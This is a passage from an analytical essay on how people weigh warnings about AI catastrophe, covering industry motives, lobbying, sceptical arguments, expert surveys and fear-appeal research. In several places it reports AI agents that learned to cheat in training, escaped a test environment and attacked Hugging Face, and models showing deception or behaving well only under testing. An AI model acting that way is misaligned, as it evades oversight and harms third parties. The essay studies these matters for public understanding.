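The last row shows that the charge of doomerism, if true, would weaken even sincere warnings as evidence. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, so the charge of marketing hardly applies to him. But if people in his field alarm one another whatever the evidence, an outsider learns little more from a sincere resignation than from a press release. Anyone who makes this charge should therefore have evidence about how these people form their beliefs, and calling them religious is not evidence.

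The second row shows why a suspect motive does not prove a claim false. If a company would give the warning whether or not it were true, the warning is not evidence either way, and belief should stay at 5%. Belief should fall only if the company would be *less* likely to warn when the danger is real. Someone could argue this from the history of tobacco, since cigarette makers did not advertise the link with cancer, but even then belief falls only to about 3% in this example. No choice of numbers in the table justifies going from "they would say that anyway" to "so it is false".

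A company's silence is also evidence. With the numbers for the first company, a failure to warn should lower belief from 5% to about 1%. So a person who treats the companies' warnings as meaningless should not have been reassured if the companies had said nothing.

Several warnings together are weaker evidence than they seem. If the company's warning and the employee's were independent, together they would raise belief to about 44%. But an employee learns much of what they know from colleagues, and the whole group may be making the same mistake. Hubinger's estimate, which came in reply to Coxon's posts, adds less evidence than it would if the two had never worked at the same company.

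### Organised doubt

People who dismiss a danger can also have suspect motives. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, considered whether companies or others might spread doubt about superintelligence for political ends. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express publicly to achieve something else. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

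The classic example began in the 1950s, when tobacco companies responded to research linking smoking with cancer. To make regulation seem premature, they only had to persuade the public and officials that scientists had not settled the question, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain, toxic chemicals and global warming. Baum notes that ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company professed doubt in its publicity campaigns.

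In 2018 Baum found no advertising campaigns about superintelligence like the tobacco industry's, and only hints of politicised scepticism. Some AI academics seemed to play down the subject to protect their field, which had lost funding after earlier predictions failed. Baum nevertheless thought that such a campaign could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco, because many of the experts work for companies that regulation would affect, there are many honest sceptics, and some of the companies run the platforms where people get their news. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, either, since none exists yet and building one might cause the catastrophe.

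AI differs from tobacco in two ways that make the comparison less damning for sceptics. Outside scientists counted deaths to establish that smoking causes cancer, whereas the case that AI could cause a catastrophe rests on forecasts and much smaller incidents. Several leading AI companies are also warning about the risk, whereas tobacco companies denied theirs. Baum also foresaw that a company might express concern to look responsible and escape regulation, and compared this to greenwashing.

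By 2026 the AI industry was spending heavily on politics. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A group funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a state legislator in New York. Public First, which supports stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

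People can oppose AI regulation without denying that AI is dangerous, and much of the publicity that opponents paid for promoted American AI or warned about China. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes how Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future, spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. In the advertisements, the group asked people to help the American industry "beat China". WIRED revealed that it also paid social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, that campaign began with influencers praising American AI in posts about daily life and later presented Chinese AI as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* adds that marketing agencies offered $5,000 per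 video, and that OpenAI denied giving the group any funding or support. These campaigns may have made a slowdown seem dangerous, but they did not tell people that AI was safe.

The closest thing to organised doubt is a set of influencer posts that came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the industry. The articles included defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Most posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, cautioned that the investigators had not conclusively linked the posts to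 Nvidia.

There is good evidence that people in the AI industry pay to prevent regulation, and some evidence that someone has paid for attacks on those who give the warnings. The investigations did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. They also cannot discredit everyone who makes the same arguments for free. A financial motive does not prove a paid sceptic wrong, just as Anthropic's IPO does not prove Amodei wrong.

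### When distrust adds to concern

Many people who distrust AI leaders are still concerned about the danger, so distrust does not simply make people reject the warnings. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults distrusted AI leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must have been in both groups. Likewise, at least 60% must have both distrusted the leaders and supported making companies meet independent safety standards, which 86% favoured even if the standards slowed development.

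When an AI company warns that AI is dangerous, it also implies that the company can be trusted to build it anyway. A person who believes the warning but distrusts the company should be more worried than someone who accepts both claims. That person may also doubt the safety of what the company has already built.

Amodei has argued that distrust of the industry is older than the warnings. Some critics blamed him and other AI leaders for turning the public against AI by talking about its risks. In an August 2026 statement, reprinted by Willison (2026) in *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”*, Amodei replied that the hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" going back decades. Ordinary people, he wrote, suspect that companies, governments and the tech industry are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He did not think a glossy marketing campaign would help, because most people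 find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He thought that actually curing cancer would work. This explanation clears Amodei of blame, which suits him, but it could still be right. Quinnipiac's figures are consistent with it but do not confirm it, because they do not measure how much people trust the leaders of other industries or how much they trusted AI leaders in the past.

Distrust also makes reassurance less convincing. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, has called the risks of AI overblown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chipmaker would say this 95% of the time if AI were safe and 85% of the time if it were dangerous. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that AI is dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 4.5% after hearing it.

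Some politicians have used this distrust to argue for legislation. After senators questioned Huang on 3 December about matters including the risk of advanced chips reaching China, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress must pass laws. Her argument does not depend on believing the industry's warnings. Under a voluntary agreement, the public has to rely on the companies' word, so people who don't trust it have a reason to want inspectors and penalties, whether the companies are predicting disaster or offering reassurance.

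## Reasoned doubt and how it differs from denial

A sceptic with a financial motive can still be right, so the case against an AI catastrophe has to be judged on its arguments. The best ones come from researchers who expect AI to change the world and have explained in detail why they think the warnings are wrong or overstated.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

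They argue that a more capable model changes little by itself. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Forecasts that ignore these steps can fail even when the technology works. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outperform them. By 2025, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

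If adoption is slow, people can catch failures before they trust AI with anything vital. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. A model might still behave well only during testing. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider this an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. For failures that get through, they rely on defences that work however the AI behaves, such as secure infrastructure, limits on what each program can access, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically.

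However, slow adoption does not protect anyone from an attacker. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a person who wants to do harm with AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The same must be true of AI agents that attack without anyone telling them to, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, which had not adopted them.

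Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who, by their account, accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will change the job market slowly. But Thompson thinks AI's unexpected new abilities justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They reply that such restrictions would delay access to these models by only a few months. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best.

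They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses first. For years, software has found security flaws on a scale no person could match, and it ended up making systems safer because defenders could use it too. But they don't expect AI's arrival to go smoothly by default, and they call the American government's preparations underwhelming. Their case for calm therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done.

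Critics also doubt that the past is a good guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to emerge able to do the things that Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't.

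Narayanan's lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, Narayanan added that human control could break down if AI fully improved itself with no people involved, and that such self-improvement may be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Narayanan still expects people to remain essential, because much of the work between one task and the next is too vague to hand over to AI.

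In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and the *AI 2027* team agree that alignment is unsolved. Both want to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself and to prevent unmonitored self-improvement. The two camps disagree mainly about whether and how soon AI will stop behaving like other technologies.

### Probabilities of something that has never happened

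In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates such as p(doom) have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can use physics and observations of thousands of small impacts to calculate how often a large one should happen. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no reliable theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

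In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

Forecasters' records are little help in choosing between such estimates. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, reliably showing which forecaster was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts.

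This problem is much less serious for larger estimates, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. A forecaster's record can reveal whether they routinely give a 10% chance to things that almost never happen. If 30 independent events each had a 10% chance of happening, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of them did. However, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

The lack of a sound basis for forecasts is also a problem for anyone confident that the risk is tiny. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter at the time, asked in a comment how, if forecasts are so unreliable, anyone can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse.

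In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compared it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The astronomers were right to keep measuring, and a risk that is speculative in this sense should be investigated for the same reason.

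Governments cannot avoid probabilities entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they also cautiously recommend encouraging companies to release their models openly, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if they think such an AI is fairly unlikely, even if they never estimate the probability.

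### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. An early version appears in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), which contrasts "doomsayers" with reformers who worry about racist policing and about hiring systems that mark down women's CVs. It warns against letting apocalyptic predictions weaken the push for rules needed now. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven was harsher, accusing people of using vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

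*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues that the debate also neglects catastrophes short of extinction because it concentrates on whether AI could kill literally everyone. It cites a RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few working warheads. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would still be a catastrophe and could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

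A warning can distract people and still be true. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with newspaper-style headlines found no sign that reading about existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms, though politicians' time and research budgets are more limited than readers' concern. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, argues that the different worries together are a single reason to take care.

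Sometimes the remedies do conflict. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a dangerous system, but it would also give more power to the few companies allowed to continue. Someone who worries mainly about inequality or surveillance could accept that extinction is possible and still oppose that policy.

### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys of experts can be found to support either side. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2,778 researchers took part, and half gave a probability of 5% or more. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey in which only 3% worried most about out-of-control AI that threatens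 human existence. Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype.

But the two results are compatible, because the London survey measured salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important, while AI Impacts tried to measure belief. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and is certain that it is already spreading false information, may well name misinformation when asked what worries them most.

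The London team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, compared with 4.0% for privacy and 4.5% for bias. Researchers who didn't mention a risk were not necessarily dismissing it, because the question asked only what worried them most. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control. Because an answer could fall into several categories, the share that mentioned existential risk, alignment or both was somewhere between 4.0% and 7.4%. Some people who wrote "misuse" may have had engineered plagues in mind, but few gave details. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them. Researchers answered before the events of 2026, so their priorities may have changed.

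The AI Impacts survey has its own problems. Roughly one in seven of the approximately 20,000 researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined because many questions seemed to take the danger for granted. Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Van Erven took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that such surveys attract people keen to be heard. If those people worry more than their colleagues, the median is too high. A respondent who has never considered the question may also write 5% to mean "unlikely".

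The first survey probably understates how many researchers take the danger seriously, because someone who mentions no fear of extinction in answer to an open question may still think it possible. The second may overstate the number, because someone who gives a probability may never have worried about it. Neither survey measures how large the danger is. Dietterich doubted that most respondents to such surveys had done any careful risk analysis.

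Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to put the risk at zero. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Someone who can't tell which group was right could weight the two equally, which gives about 1.7%. Even someone who is 90% sure that the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, should estimate it at 1%. The superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which is some reason to give them less weight, although predicting progress and predicting extinction are different skills.

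### Doubting what AI can do and doubting that it is dangerous

Some sceptics think AI will never be very capable. Others expect it to become extremely capable but think people will keep it under control. The two positions have fared differently in 2026.

Broad doubts about AI's abilities have held up poorly. A popular argument holds that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat likely combinations of words from their training text. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that work with Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The model may still produce its answers by predicting words, but that is no longer a reason to expect little of them.

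Narrower doubts have lasted longer. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to the essay list in their *At a glance*. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be better than any person at the engineering needed to train large models, but does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. The claim that AI would take decades to transform the economy has also held up so far. As of May, unemployment in the United States was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

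Doubts about whether AI is dangerous need different evidence from doubts about what it can do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it, apparently in response to Alpöge's announcement. The proof supports the first claim far better than the second. A system can be brilliant at mathematics without pursuing goals that nobody gave it or resisting attempts to switch it off. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of danger, although the agents involved were probably much weaker at mathematics than the system that produced the proof.

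The argument that AI can't hurt us because it can't reason is no longer a serious one. Someone who accepts everything AI has achieved and still expects engineers to keep it away from power grids and weapons may be wrong, but their position has not yet been refuted.

### The dispute over "AI denialism"

In December 2025 Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, published an essay on "the rise of AI denialism", an argument he also made in VentureBeat. Commentators were saying that progress had stalled, that AI produced only "slop", and that the boom was a bubble. Rosenberg thought the evidence plainly contradicted them and asked why the public believed them anyway. He suggested that people were in denial, the first stage of grief in a popular account, because they feared that humans would soon no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth.

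Rosenberg's theory is about motives, but he gave no evidence for that part of it. The essay in VentureBeat cites rising investment and surveys of businesses, which may show that AI is useful but don't explain why anyone doubts it. Many people were disappointed by an AI product that failed at something they needed, and they could conclude that it was overrated without grieving. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a believer can interpret any objection as another symptom.

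Rosenberg also warns in the essay that AI systems may learn to read people's emotions and manipulate them. Rosenberg argued the case against AI at a 2026 debate described in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI & XR* (2026).

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political writer Mounk divides denialist articles by their main claim: that AI is incompetent, that it is a stochastic parrot, or that it will have little economic effect. One opponent he names is the New Yorker essayist Jia Tolentino, who called AI "gross" and admitted never having used ChatGPT. But Tolentino also complained that AI makes people lonelier and hides bias, and a person can believe both while thinking AI is very powerful.

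Mounk's third kind of denial also includes a respectable position. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Mounk attributes AI's small economic effect so far to organisations being slow to change. In a later interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk was sympathetic to much of Narayanan's argument, and Narayanan called existential threats from AI a valid thing to worry about. Mounk also admitted that he found it hard to act on the belief that AI will transform everything, which is closer to what Cohen calls implicatory denial than anything in the articles Mounk criticised.

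Bender (2026), a computational linguist who co-wrote *The AI Con*, objected in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that Rosenberg argued with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers", and that accusing opponents of denial dismisses them as frightened or badly informed. Bender argued that people who campaign against data centres or for artists' rights are not hiding from AI, but that they reject how both its promoters and its doomers frame it and want to talk about who profits and who gets hurt.

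In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens argued that Rosenberg conflated denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, with denial, a psychological reaction to something painful, and so treated disagreement as a mental disorder. Stevens would accept the word "denialist" for someone who says that AI systems never improve, but he thinks most critics don't say that.

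Both objections to Rosenberg's method are sound, but the claim that AI progress had hit a wall still turned out to be wrong, whatever its supporters' state of mind. When the business professor Ethan Mollick invited critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they could find, Bender also declined, replying that it was not a critic's job to do the companies' testing for them. That is a fair reason not to work for free, and complaints about labour or political power don't depend on such tests. But a critic who also says that AI can't do something needs to explain what result would count against that claim.

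The dispute is about whether people underrate AI's abilities and effects. Neither Rosenberg nor Mounk was mainly accusing people of refusing to believe in a catastrophe, so even if their use of "denialism" were fully justified, it would not show that people who reject that danger are in denial.

### Four questions to ask a doubter

It is more useful to examine how people argue than to guess how they feel. Four questions help to tell reasoned doubt from denial:

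1. *Do they say what evidence would change their mind?* Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They found it hard to say exactly how much of a lead would count, but a large one would clearly prove them wrong.
2. *Do they update when the evidence comes?* In September, Narayanan declined to rely on the finding that AI agents are poor at open-ended research, because AI might soon overcome that weakness. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that self-improvement will run away but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and writes, "I could well be next."
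3. *Do they hold reassuring claims to the same standard?* When a disappointing product from OpenAI, GPT-5, brought new readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's work, the two asked in AI as Normal Technology how good those readers' evidence could be if a single release had changed their view.
4. *Do they answer the actual argument?* Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. But AI could be more likely to save humanity than to destroy it and still have a one in ten chance of destroying it.

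The Breakthrough Journal essay is a good sceptical statement to try them on, because it is recent and discusses the evidence. Its writers see no clear sign of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards. This implies that an incident with such a model would matter to them, though they don't say how serious it would have to be.

They acknowledge the attack on Hugging Face. They explain that training had rewarded the agents for cheating that went unnoticed, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a huge computing budget, turned off its usual safeguards, and ran them in a poorly secured test environment. They compare such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is reasonable for a test, but these agents escaped the test environment and attacked another company.

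The writers are less careful with reassuring claims. They want a detailed path to extinction before they take the risk seriously, yet they call the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products powerful without giving evidence that those safeguards would have stopped the agents.

They do worst on the fourth question. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. But an AI can go against the intentions of either its developer or its user, and a model that helps a terrorist goes against its developer's. They also spend much of their effort on whether AI is conscious or has a will of its own, but Amodei's warning does not require either. They themselves describe agents that learned to cheat in training and went on cheating elsewhere, which is a clear example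 of what people who worry about misalignment fear. Their doubt is still reasoned despite this weakness, and their demand for specific pathways to disaster is fair.

On the alarmed side, the AI Futures Project predicts that self-improvement within two to ten years will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Events can't refute this prediction until the mid-2030s. The team's scenario in *AI 2027* is more useful here because it gives dates for many earlier steps.

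The team has checked those steps and reported its misses. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the team found at one point that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as predicted. The second figure matters more because the forecast depends on that feedback. Todd later put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

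The prediction is weakest on equal standards. If the answer to every limit on AI is that a cleverer AI will get around it, no evidence of a limit can count against the prediction. A cleverer AI may get around some limits, but intelligence alone can't supply more chips or make a slow experiment finish early. The team does better at engaging with its opponents. Its members have debated Narayanan and Kapoor several times and wrote an article with them about where they agree, which is more than most people on either side have done.

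## Why belief in the danger seldom leads to action

Many people accept the warnings about AI but still treat other problems as more pressing. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain reported that only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and that 25% expected extinction but didn't rank AI that highly. So about 93% of the voters who expected extinction (25 ÷ 27) thought at least two other issues mattered more.

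Expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how people ranked AI. About 7% of those who expected it had AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The published figures are rounded, so the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is a small share of people who say AI will probably kill everyone.

Other polls also found that AI was low on people's list of important issues. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name, in a few words, the most important political issue. The economy came first with 32%, and climate change got 1%. AI had no category of its own, although some people who said "economy" may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

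Voters who rank AI below other issues can still act on it, for example by writing to Congress. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, which gives lobbyists more influence.

### Denial, weak belief or lack of influence

The voters who expect extinction but rank AI low look like a clear case of implicatory denial, in which people accept a danger but not what follows from it. There are at least two other explanations: they may not believe in the danger very firmly, or they may see nothing useful they could do.

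Some evidence suggests that the belief is weak. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is almost twice The Argument's figure from seven months later. The two polls used different samples and questions, but the results should not differ this much if the belief is firm.

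Even people with a strong interest in the subject are unsure how large the risk is. At the Harvard event on extinction risk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how confident they were in their estimates of it. Before the talk, only 17% were very or completely confident. However, someone who can't tell whether the risk is 10% or 50% has good reason to act either way, so uncertainty about the number does not by itself explain inaction.

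Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The Argument's poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

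People may also feel powerless. Trippenbach and colleagues found in surveys and focus groups that people see AI as something that happens to them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans worried that the government had no plan for workers across whole industries losing their jobs to AI. That question was about work, but someone who doubts that the government can handle layoffs is unlikely to think that writing to their representative will stop a superintelligence.

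Whether it is sensible to do nothing depends on how much influence a person has and whose lives they count. If an evening of campaigning lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion (an invented number), the campaigner's own risk of death would fall by the same amount, which is less than the risk of dying in a car crash on the way home. But because about eight billion people are alive, the evening would save eight lives on average. Staying at home is reasonable for someone who cares only about their own safety, but harder to justify for someone who believes the number and cares about strangers.

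Nobody knows the real number. It could be a thousand times smaller, or even negative if the campaign supports a bad policy. So "there's nothing I can do" may be true, and it is denial only if it is an excuse.

Offering people an easy step that they agree would work could separate the three explanations. Those who had felt powerless would be expected to take it, those who never really believed in the danger to ignore it, and those in implicatory denial to find another reason to put it off. The Argument's poll did not include a question like this.

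### From fear to action or avoidance

Health researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because smokers often believe that cigarettes kill and smoke anyway. One of their most widely used theories is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. It describes how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten them into acting.

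*Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes how people begin to respond to a warning. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid, and then they judge whether they can do anything about it.

That second judgement also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can do it. A person who believes both tries to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. A person who doubts either tries to reduce the fear instead, which Witte called fear control. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, fear control can mean avoiding the subject, playing the danger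 down or rejecting the message.

*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* applies the model to the pandemic. People who feared the virus could lower their own risk by staying at home and wearing a mask, whatever the government did. Someone who fears AI has no comparable way to protect themselves. Signing a petition is easy, so self-efficacy is high, but few people can be confident that it will change what Anthropic or OpenAI does. By the model's logic, a frightening message about AI should therefore often lead to fear control.

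Under the model, the voters in The Argument's poll may have been frightened, seen no remedy and stopped thinking about the danger, or they may never have been frightened because they did not expect extinction to happen soon or affect them. Jain's idea that the danger seems theoretical fits the second explanation better. Campaigners would need to offer frightened people a remedy they can believe in, but they would first need to give people who feel no fear a reason to think that the danger concerns them.

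### How well fear appeals work

Witte and Mike Allen tested the model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which pooled the results of many earlier experiments. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they also gave people confidence in the remedy, and produced the most defensive responses when they did not.

Larger reviews agree that offering a remedy helps, but they found no sign that frightening people without one backfires. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a person who saw a fear appeal would be closer to what it recommended than a person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Messages that did not tell people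 they could take the recommended action, or that it would work, had weaker effects but not harmful ones. The review also found no support for terror management theory's predictions about messages that mention death.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined which kind of reassurance matters. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations.

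| Content or topic of the fear appeal | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Says that the recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Does not say whether the action works | 0.18 |
| Casts doubt on whether the action works | 0.23 |
| Says that people are able to do it | 0.29 |
| Does not say whether people are able to do it | 0.31 |
| Is about cancer | 0.55 |
| Is about the environment or society | 0.06 |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could do it made no difference. If the same is true of AI, campaigners should spend less time explaining that writing to Congress takes five minutes and more time explaining how a particular law would reduce the danger. Surprisingly, messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect, although only 17 comparisons tested this.

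The last row is the most relevant to AI and the least encouraging. Fear appeals about the environment or society barely worked, perhaps because no one person can fix the problem. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer, but a driver who sells their car has almost no effect on the climate. Bigsby and Albarracín did not test that explanation, and the row is based on only 11 comparisons. But four fifths of the messages they studied were about health, so the overall average probably exaggerates what a warning about AI would achieve.

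Most experiments also measure what people intend to do, which is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* found that road-safety messages frightened people a great deal but did not significantly change how they drove.

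*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy, and found six. In those experiments, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, as the extended parallel process model predicts, though six is a small number of studies for settling a decades-long dispute.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones. A frightening message might therefore persuade someone to sign a petition about AI but not to spend years campaigning.

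### Which messages about AI people find persuasive

The best-known test of messages about AI comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

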